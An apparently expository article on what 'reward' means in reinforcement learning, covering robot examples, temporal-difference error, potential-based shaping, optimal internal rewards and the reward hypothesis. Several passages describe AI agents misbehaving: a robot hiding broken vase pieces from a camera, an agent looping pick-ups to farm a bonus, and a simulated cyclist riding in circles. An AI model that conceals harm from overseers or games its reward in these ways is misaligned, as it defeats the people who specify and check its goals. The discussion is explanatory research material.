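The choice does affect how we describe the agent's goal. For Sutton and Barto, the environment sets a task and the agent tries to do well at it, while for Goldberg, the agent judges the world by its own standard. Goldberg's description is natural for a squirrel but less natural for the parcel robot, because engineers chose the robot's standard, regardless of where the code that applies it runs.

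### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Critics also differ in what information they can use. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished reward functions that depend only on an agent's behaviour and its effects in the world from those that also depend on the agent's thoughts. He calls the first kind "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without reference to the mind.

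A reward function isn't behaviorist if the reward can change when only the agent's thoughts change, while its actions and their results stay the same. Suppose the parcel robot breaks a vase and pushes the pieces under a cupboard, where the critic's camera can't see them. A behaviorist critic gives it the same score as a robot that broke nothing, unless the pieces turn up later. A critic that could read the robot's plans might penalise it for intending to hide the pieces, even before it moved. Byrnes worries that behaviorist rewards can teach an agent not to get caught when its designers wanted it not to misbehave.

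Whether a reward depends on the agent's thoughts or on the world outside it is independent of the other distinctions, including where the critic is located. A critic on a server in the basement could inspect the robot's plans, while a critic inside the robot might look only at the shelf. People's rewards also appear to depend on thoughts, because remembering a kind act can be pleasant long after the act itself.

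Barto had already allowed for this in his redrawn diagram, where memories and beliefs are part of the internal environment, so a reward function can take them into account. He lists the robot's current policy, value estimates and model of the world among the things that might influence its reward signals. In the playroom program, for example, the light comes on in the same way each time, but the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.05 because the program has learned to expect the light.

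A reward for surprise is somewhat hard to classify under the boundary rule, because the playroom program changes its future rewards just by learning, without doing anything further to the room. It doesn't change them arbitrarily, since a fixed learning rule updates its predictions from what it observes. But if the program could choose what to predict, it could keep predicting darkness every time it pressed the switch and collect the full reward for surprise, however often it had turned on the light before.

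## Reward as a change in the world that helps reach a goal

Under the outcome definition, the open door is a reward because it helps the parcel robot make its delivery. But "helps" can mean at least three things, and each gives a different version of the definition:

- In the *achievement version*, a change is a reward if it achieves the goal. Only the parcel's arrival on the shelf counts.
- In the *chance version*, a change is a reward if it raises the chance that the agent will achieve the goal. The open door counts, whether or not the robot has seen it yet.
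- In the *estimate version*, a change is a reward if it raises the agent's own estimate of that chance. The open door counts once the robot has seen it and taken it into account.

The achievement version is close to how people talk about prizes and finished jobs. It also gives the same results as a working critic that rewards only deliveries. But it excludes changes that only help the agent reach its goal, such as the open door.

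In the chance version, let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent will achieve its goal from state *s*. A change from *s* to *s*′ is a reward if *p*(*s*′) is higher than *p*(*s*), and the difference *p*(*s*′) − *p*(*s*) is the *gain*. A negative gain is a loss. The estimate version replaces *p* with the agent's estimate of it. If a goal allows degrees of success, a score for whole histories has to replace the probability.

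The probability also depends on what the agent will do. Having a key in its gripper doesn't make a robot more likely to complete a delivery if it has never learned to use keys. If *p* assumed the best possible policy, the key would still count as a reward for this robot. The calculations below assume the policy the robot actually follows, because the definition is about what helps this particular agent.

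### The robot and the key

Suppose a spare key is somewhere near the corridor. The robot has a 0.4 chance of making the delivery without the key, since somebody might open the door from inside. Having the key raises the chance only to 0.9, because the lock sometimes jams. The robot receives a reward signal of 1 for making the delivery and 0 for everything else, and later signals count as much as earlier ones.

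When the robot picks up the key, it receives a reward signal of 0, but its chance of delivery rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. When it puts the parcel on the shelf, it receives a signal of 1, but the chance rises from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1. The gains add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.4 to 1. Any other successful route from the same start would give the same total, because each gain is measured from the chance reached in the previous step.

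In a second run, the robot doesn't find the key. The wind blows the door open while the camera points at the floor, and the true chance rises to 0.7. The reward signal stays at 0 and the robot's estimate stays at 0.4. When the robot checks the door a minute later, as scheduled, its estimate rises to 0.7, although nothing in the corridor changes at that moment.

| Event | Reward signal | Gain in true chance | Gain in the robot's estimate |
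|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: the robot picks up the key | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run 1: it delivers the parcel | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Run 2: the door blows open unseen | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Run 2: the robot sees the open door | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Run 2: it delivers the parcel | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The estimate version therefore depends more on the information the robot receives about the world than on the world itself. A shadow that looked like an open door would also raise the robot's estimate, so it would count as a reward under this version until the robot reached the door and found it shut.

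### Value and the temporal-difference error

If the robot receives a signal of 1 for delivery and there is no discounting, its chance of delivery from any state is what is called that state's value in reinforcement learning.

Many learning programs keep an estimate of value, *V*, and correct it after every step using the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward signal for the latest step, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for this robot. The error compares the old estimate with a newer one that takes the latest step into account. For the key, δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Delivery ends the run, so the value of the final state is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1.

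These numbers equal the gains in the robot's estimate. As long as the critic scores deliveries correctly, the estimate version of the outcome definition picks out exactly the steps with a positive temporal-difference error. If the program corrects each estimate by a tenth of the error, it raises its value for the corridor from 0.4 to 0.45 after finding the key.

So the standard theory treats helpful changes as increases in value, not as rewards. A supporter of the signal definition can add that the key has value only because deliveries produce reward. Psychologists make a similar distinction between primary and secondary reinforcers.

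The match fails if the critic is faulty. When the shelf sensor sends a point for a parcel still in the gripper, the temporal-difference error can be positive although the robot is no closer to a delivery. The robot's value estimate predicts points, which no longer correspond to deliveries.

Gains also differ from reward signals in how they add up. If the probabilities are accurate and the policy stays fixed, the expected gain at every step is zero, because the current chance of delivery already accounts for everything that might happen next. Suppose the robot chooses with equal probability between waiting by the door, which gives a 0.3 chance of delivery, and searching a drawer, which gives 0.5. The average is the 0.4 it started with, so choosing the drawer is a gain of 0.1 and choosing the door is a loss of 0.1. The drawer contains the key half the time. Finding the key raises the chance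 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, while finding the drawer empty wastes so much time that the chance drops to 0.1, a loss of 0.4.

Under the chance version, better robots get less reward for a successful delivery. A robot that starts with a 0.4 chance of success gains a total of 0.6 when it delivers, while a more capable one that starts at 0.95 gains only 0.05. The total gain measures how much better things turned out than expected, so it is a poor measure of how well the robot does its job.

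### Luck, unused keys and threats

The gust of wind is pure luck. Neither the chance version nor the signal definition requires a reward to be for something the agent did, though some people would add that condition. We can separate luck from merit by dividing the gain. Of the 0.5 the robot gained on its way to the key, 0.1 came from choosing the drawer and 0.4 from the drawer's contents. In reinforcement learning, the part due to the choice is called the *advantage* of that action.

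Now suppose the robot picks up the key, but a passer-by holds the door open, so the key contributes nothing to the robot getting in. If a reward had to contribute to the actual success, nobody could tell whether the key was a reward until the run was over. The chance version counts the key as a reward as soon as the robot picks it up, because having it makes success more likely. A fire extinguisher likewise makes a household safer even if it is never needed. But a resource that the agent wouldn't use in any situation doesn't raise its chance of success.

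Threats make it unclear what a change should be compared with. Suppose a caretaker comes to bolt the door, and the robot's chance of reaching its goal falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Then the caretaker gets a phone call and leaves, and the chance returns to 0.4. If a reward is a rise in this chance, the phone call is a reward of 0.3, although the robot is no better off than before the caretaker came. This is reasonable if the caretaker's arrival counts as a loss of 0.3. If losses didn't count, a robot that people repeatedly threatened and spared would accumulate rewards without becoming more likely to reach its goal.

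Protection is harder to count as a reward. If a colleague stands at the door all afternoon and stops anyone from bolting it, the chance of reaching the goal stays at 0.4, so there is no change to call a reward. The colleague's help is visible only in comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which requires choosing an alternative, such as an empty corridor or a different colleague.

### Is every improvement a reward?

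An obvious objection to the chance version is that it counts every improvement in the robot's chance of reaching its goal as a reward. That chance rises slightly when somebody inside the room finishes a phone call early, or when an electrician three floors down prevents a power cut. Many other events in the building probably raise it a little too. The robot would get rewards constantly, nearly all without knowing it. Ignoring gains below, say, 0.01 would rule out some of these events but still leave many that nobody calls rewards.

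A defender can reply that this breadth is useful for explanation. Suppose an engineer wants to know why the robot delivered its parcel on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. The reward log contains only the outcomes, 1 for Tuesday and 0 for Wednesday, which the engineer already knows. A record of gains and losses in the chance of delivery would show that the robot found the key on Tuesday and how much the key improved its chance. These changes would also add up exactly to the difference between the starting chance and the final 1 or 0.

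The same breadth doesn't help with learning, because the robot can't learn from changes it never observes, and nobody in a real building knows the true chances. So the reply works only for explanation. Even there, the engineer could call the key a cause of the success instead of a reward, though the gains are worth measuring under either name.

Some gains are easy to detect, though, and a critic can pay for those.

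### Paying for progress

A robot that starts with no skills may wander for days before its first delivery, and until then every reward signal is 0. Engineers often add extra signals for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. A critic can also reward progress in knowledge. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a program receives reward for improving its predictions, not for making correct ones.

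If the parcel robot receives a reward of 0.5 whenever it picks up the key, it could collect rewards for ever by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a real case from 1998 in which two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

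Rewarding the robot for the key only once would stop the looping, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best. Suppose going through an open window into the room gives a 0.95 chance of delivery, compared with 0.9 for fetching the key, so the window is the better route. With a single bonus of 0.5 for the key, the expected returns are 0.95 for the window and 1.4 for the key, and the robot learns to fetch the key even though delivery is less likely that way.

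Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which usually reflects how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *a* is the action. The extra reward depends on the action only through the state it leads to.

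If the robot's potential is 0.4 without the key and 0.9 with it, the robot receives 0.5 for picking up the key and loses 0.5 for dropping it, so it gains nothing by repeating the two actions. In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. The reward signal for delivery is then 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The combined reward signals equal the gains from the first run in the table.

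A run that ends in failure without the key gets a total reward of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, while a successful run gets 0.6. The difference is 1, as it was before shaping. Over a run, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state, because all the potentials in the middle cancel. The robot's actions can't change this amount. Fetching the key now gives an average total of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the window gives 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, so the window is the better route again.

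In a navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the discounted total of extra reward is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the original task reward separates the two outcomes. The individual extra rewards still guide the agent along the way.

Klassen's slides give a proof that covers discounting and chance. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

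*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*R* + γ max *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *R* is the reward for the step and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(*s*′) inside the brackets. The result is

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = expected value of [*R* + *F* + γ max (*Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with *Q*\* − Φ in place of *Q*\*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), which leaves the best action unchanged. A similar identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

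Ng and colleagues also proved that any other way of altering the rewards, apart from changing their scale, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who wants to reward every helpful change must therefore also penalize every setback.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state. An agent could then tell whether an action was good without looking further ahead. But the agent is still trying to learn those values, so designers use rough guesses. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the direct route. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially.

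Recent work applies the idea to reasoning and language. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for computer-checked proofs that rises with each valid step and collapses at the first error. Because the true values are unknown, the paper uses this potential as a model of a good signal, without claiming the guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from grouped data and uses their differences to assign credit to individual steps in long tasks for language-model agents.

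The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent finds them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit by drawing the agent's exploration away from useful places.

The estimate version has another problem because its potential would be the agent's own estimate, which changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Later work extended the guarantee to changing potentials, but only if the extra rewards still take the form of a difference between potentials, so it doesn't cover bonuses that change arbitrarily over time.

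### Searching for the best reward function

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) started from the goal alone and searched for the reward function that served it best, whereas shaping starts with a reward signal that already expresses the goal. They scored each simulated agent's life by its *fitness*, a stand-in for reproductive success. The agent never received this score and learned only from its reward signals. An *optimal reward function* is the one that gives a particular kind of learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

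In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for each step it was not hungry, and eating kept it from being hungry for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, it had a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water were in different corners in different lives, so each agent had to learn the way to them.

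The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each function, they simulated lives in randomly chosen environments and averaged the fitness, using whichever of several learning settings worked best. The best function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for neither.

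A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 more reward when it wasn't thirsty, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some functions made water so rewarding that the agents rarely went thirsty but didn't eat often enough. Water is helpful under the chance version, but its reward had to be the right size for the learner.

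A second experiment, which Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) describe in more detail, put food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat at the very next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. The search covered 54,000 reward functions, and in the basic condition each life lasted 10,000 steps. The best reward function paid for opening boxes as well as for eating:

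| Agent and boxes | Best reward function | Best fitness-based reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
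| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

A box is half-open only for the step after the agent opens it, so the 0.2 and 0.1 are in effect rewards for opening boxes. Agents with the best reward function moved back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward function mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

In another condition, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for the other hungry states, so opening boxes was still the better option. The agents practised on the empty boxes and could collect food as soon as it appeared.

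Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but these agents didn't take the time to eat. Whether a newly opened box is a reward for such an agent depends on the policy used to calculate *p*. The open box barely raises the agent's chance of eating under its actual policy, although an agent with a better policy would be one step from eating.

In a third experiment, which gave the most extreme result, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only from the same square. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned its moves with a learned model that did not track where it had already looked, so it expected to find worms where it had eaten before.

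The reward function had two parts, one for eating and one for trying an action that the bird hadn't taken recently in its current square. The second part was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there, so it was 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.99 after 100. The table gives the number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments.

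| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| No reward, random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it kept returning to places where its model wrongly predicted food. The best reward function mainly rewarded exploration, including visits to empty corridors.

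These worlds are small and artificial, and the researchers set some details to produce the effect. For example, they chose how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them would be a good strategy. The experiments show that the best reward signal can differ greatly from the goal, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and the bird could not find that policy with its faulty model. According to the 2010 paper, the effect of shaping also wears off as the agent learns, because adding a potential is equivalent to starting with different value estimates. In the world where food arrived late, a shaping reward for opening boxes might have worn off before the food appeared.

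In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separate the designer's reward function, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward function that the agent tries to maximise. Most research assumes that the two are the same. They claim that an agent with limited computing power, memory or knowledge can often serve the designer better with a different internal reward, and that the best internal reward depends on the limitation.

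They first tested this on a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm sometimes required planning eight steps ahead, so a bird with a shorter horizon often saw no reward within reach and had no reason to prefer one direction over another. An extra reward for actions not taken recently made it search systematically. In some cases, a bird with the best internal reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

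The advantage disappeared at both extremes of planning depth. A bird that didn't plan at all moved randomly regardless of its reward function, and one that could plan eight steps ahead already acted optimally with the designer's reward.

When the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see distant worms, it ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps with the designer's reward. With the best internal reward, it ate about 15,000, or 0.0745 per step. An agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked ate 0.1153 per step, so the internal reward made up for much of the bird's missing memory but not all of it.

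The best internal reward depended on the agent's limitations. In another world, the agent's location sensor could not distinguish two neighbouring squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised the agent for going where its model had made errors. With this reward, the agent learned to walk around the room, and its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room.

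Sorg and colleagues then tried a world with a fan that blew the agent away from its food. The reward tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 in the fan world, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned for the fan and 0.0335 for the designer's reward. A penalty for entering places that the agent models badly may therefore be useful in more than one environment, although two similar grids are a narrow test.

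They also conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from an internal reward that differed from the designer's. The planning experiment fits this, since the benefit vanished at eight steps. If the conjecture is right, an internal reward that helps a weak agent may become unnecessary as the agent improves, and the designer would have to check whether it still serves the original goal.

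## When a goal can be turned into a reward signal

A designer who checks a reward signal against a goal assumes that some signal could match the goal. If every goal about outcomes has a matching signal, the signal definition and the outcome definition differ in little more than wording. Any change for the better could be recorded as a number, and the sum of these numbers would rank outcomes exactly as the goal does. But if some of these goals have no matching signal, there are improvements that no reward signal can track.

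In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals can be turned into a reward signal. Any goal that meets four conditions can be, but computing the signal may require a perfect memory of the past. If the goal also meets a fifth condition, computing the signal requires no memory.

### From a ranking to a number

A *history* is everything an agent has observed and done so far. As in Amir and colleagues' definition, a goal also ranks gambles between histories, such as a 0.7 chance of a run that ends in a delivery and a 0.3 chance of one that ends in the corridor. The four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

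- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana is at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- *Independence*: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin toss for an apple or chocolate is better than the same toss for a banana or chocolate, whatever the bias of the coin.
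- *Continuity*: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some bias of the coin makes a toss for an apple or chocolate exactly as good as a banana.

A ranking meets all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function*, *u*, that gives each history a number so that the better gamble is always the one with the higher average utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step brings:

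*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* · *t*) − *u*(*h*)

Here *h* is the history so far, *t* is the latest step (an observation and the action that follows it), and *h* · *t* is the history with that step added. When we add up these rewards over a run, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the finished history minus a constant. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore also serves the goal as well as possible.

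This formalizes the outcome definition, since a step earns a positive reward exactly when it makes the history better by the goal's standard. The utility function determines which version of the definition we get. If a history has utility 1 when it contains a delivery and 0 otherwise, only the delivery earns a reward. If its utility is the chance of a delivery from the point where the history ends, the door opening also earns a reward. When the door blows open while the camera points at the floor, the change appears in the designer's history but not yet in the robot's, so only the designer could reward it at that moment.

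The formula takes the whole history as its input. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may therefore be unable to compute the reward, and so may an outside observer with the same limitation. If nobody can compute an improvement, it counts as a reward only under the outcome definition, which treats a reward as a helpful change in the world.

### The fifth axiom

A critic without a memory needs a *Markov reward*, which depends on the latest observation and action alone. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, guarantees that one exists. It concerns what happens when we put the same step *t* in front of two histories, *A* and *B*. The step may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every *A* and *B*, but it may not reverse the preference. In terms of utility:

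*u*(*t* · *A*) − *u*(*t* · *B*) = γ(*t*) [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

The axiom itself uses only gambles, because it is a condition on the ranking and not on the numbers. With *p* = 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), the axiom is:

*p* (*t* · *A*) + (1 − *p*) *B* ∼ *p* (*t* · *B*) + (1 − *p*) *A*

Here *p* is a probability, and ∼ means "exactly as good as". Suppose *t* is a minute's wait in the corridor, *A* is a run with a delivery and *B* is a run without one. If γ(*t*) is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses between *A* and *B*, with the wait before *A* on the left side and before *B* on the right, and the two sides have to be equally good. They aren't if early deliveries are better under the goal, so such a goal needs a γ(*t*) below 1.

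The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a ranking meets all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function *r*, a discount function γ with values from 0 to 1, and a utility function *u* for the ranking, with *u* = 0 for the empty history, such that

*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

where *h* is now what comes after the step. One direction of the proof is short. Let *A* be *h* and let *B* be the empty history in the utility equation above, and write *r*(*t*) for *u*(*t*), the utility of the step on its own. Applying the result again and again turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. The discount can vary from step to step. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

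*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which proved an earlier result of this kind, stresses that unless the preferences are also additive, the agent needs both the reward and a second signal that carries the multiplier.

### Pressing a bell exactly once

Suppose the goal is to press a bell exactly once. A history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one press and 0 otherwise. The goal has a utility function, so it meets the first four axioms. Suppose also that the agent always observes the same thing, so every press is the same step, *b*.

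For a single press, the theorem's equation gives 1 = *r*(*b*) + γ(*b*) × 0, so the reward for a press is 1. For two presses it gives 0 = 1 + γ(*b*) × 1, so the discount would have to be −1, which the theorem doesn't allow. A negative discount reverses a preference, which this goal requires because the first press is good and the second is bad. Even if the theorem allowed a discount of −1, three presses would have utility 1 − 0 = 1, so the signal would fit the goal of pressing the bell an odd number of times.

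A memory of earlier presses repairs the problem. If a counter next to the bell is part of the observation, the three kinds of press are different steps and can have different rewards, with a discount of 1 throughout:

| Counter before the press | Reward for the press | Total after the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

Each reward is still the change in utility from the first formula, but the agent can now calculate it from what it observes. If the counter were in the designer's office instead, a critic could read it and send the agent the same rewards.

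Engineers build such memories with *reward machines*, which store just enough about the past to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the machine outputs a reward of 1 if the agent has previously collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The original machines can't represent noisy rewards, such as those that vary with the purity of the ore, so the paper extends them. The bell and mining examples need little memory. A goal that depends on every detail of the past would need a memory that grows with the history, and an agent would rarely see the same situation twice.

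### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, published two years before the theorem, Abel and colleagues defined tasks in terms of behaviour. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward.

A robot visits two rooms in turn and must leave the lamp on in exactly one of them. Its reward depends only on the room and on what it does there. For "on, off" to earn more than "on, on", switching the lamp off in the second room must earn more than switching it on. For "off, on" to earn more than "off, off", the reverse must be true, so no reward function can satisfy both conditions. One of Abel and colleagues' examples has the same structure. On Google DeepMind's website, they give the example of a robot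 that should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

The 2021 paper tested how often such tasks occur, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

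Memory solves the lamp task, as it did the bell task. A robot that remembers whether it left the first lamp on can earn a point for doing the opposite in the second room. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and cite later work in which adding states resolves it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that reward machines can express a ranking of this kind. Another solution is to send several reward numbers at each step. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a reward with enough dimensions can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the lamp task, one signal could count lamps left on and another could count lamps left off, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least 1 on each.

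Another of Abel and colleagues' examples requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can enforce this, but the example does little to show that goals about outcomes can't be turned into rewards. Policies that differ only in that state lead to identical histories, so they are equally good under a goal that ranks only histories.

### Several objectives, risk and lost options

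Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate first presented their objections under the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The full paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), has a more cautious title, which fits the results better because including more information in the state resolves some of the cases. They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies it does find.

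Their theorem on multiple objectives shows that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, or in a way that ranks policies as a weighted sum would. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two offices, and we score it by the number delivered to whichever office gets fewer. No fixed pair of weights can express this goal, because which office should get the next parcel depends on where the earlier ones went.

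Memory helps if we compare the two offices' tallies within each run, because the robot can keep both tallies in its state and earn a reward whenever the lower one rises. It doesn't help if we compare their averages across runs. Sending every parcel to one office leaves the other with nothing, but tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose the office gives both a decent average. The coin toss therefore ranks above both of the plans it mixes. Expected reward can't reproduce that ranking, because the coin toss's expected reward is the average of the two plans' expected rewards, which can't be higher than both.

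A Markov reward cannot always express an aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a reliable total of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might take the 5. Economists model such caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, a sentence that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes in its case against them. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can give every possible history the square root of its original total, because any reward that keeps the totals in the same order can only rescale or shift them.

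But if the running total is part of the state, a critic can give a reward equal to the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. The reliable 5 then yields a reward of about 2.24, and the gamble yields about 1.66 on average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) similarly adds a "stock" to the agent's state to solve problems that can't be solved without it. Skalse and Abate discuss a related exception, in which the layout of the environment lets the reward depend on the past. They discount it because the designer would need to know the environment in detail. That objection doesn't apply to a running total, which requires only addition.

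A penalty on variance is harder to turn into a reward. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance outcomes are equally likely and the score is the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number gives a total of 1 every time, so it scores 1. A reward function that depends on the first number can make this the best policy, but it can't reproduce the score's whole ranking. A coin toss between totals of 0 and 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than getting either total for certain. Expected utility can't rank the coin toss below both outcomes, because it is an average of their utilities.

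Skalse and Abate's third class is *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Engineers who know a building can list the rooms with no way back and penalise a robot for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function exists for every modal task in each environment, but that no single reward function works in all environments unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. They consider this unsatisfactory because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments.

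A critic with a map of each new building could identify which rooms are traps and send the score as a single number, so the signal definition still holds. However, somebody has to supply the map. The chance version of the outcome definition also requires one, because an open door helps the robot only if it leads somewhere useful. A signal that rewards every helpful change therefore needs either a critic with information about how each building works or a new reward function for each building.

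### Goals that have no single scale

Some goals violate the axioms in ways that adding memory can't fix. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward function accepts all five axioms, and should ask whether the goal meets them. They particularly doubt completeness, which requires that any two options can be ranked or judged equal. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and it is unclear what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Calling the walk and the breakfast equally good doesn't solve this, because a slightly better breakfast would then beat the walk, and someone who finds them incomparable need not agree that it does.

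The neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended single-number reward in a discussion of the paper. Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that DeWeese argued brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for experiences as different as walking on the beach and eating an apple. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from shortcuts that a limited brain takes. This explains how people manage to choose, but it doesn't show that their goals specify how much happiness a given amount of justice is worth.

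Incompleteness is no reason to prefer the outcome definition either, because a goal that doesn't rank justice against happiness also leaves open whether a change that adds one and removes the other "helps". Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what they give up by using reward and to consider other ways of expressing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas, but they don't ask anyone to abandon reward.

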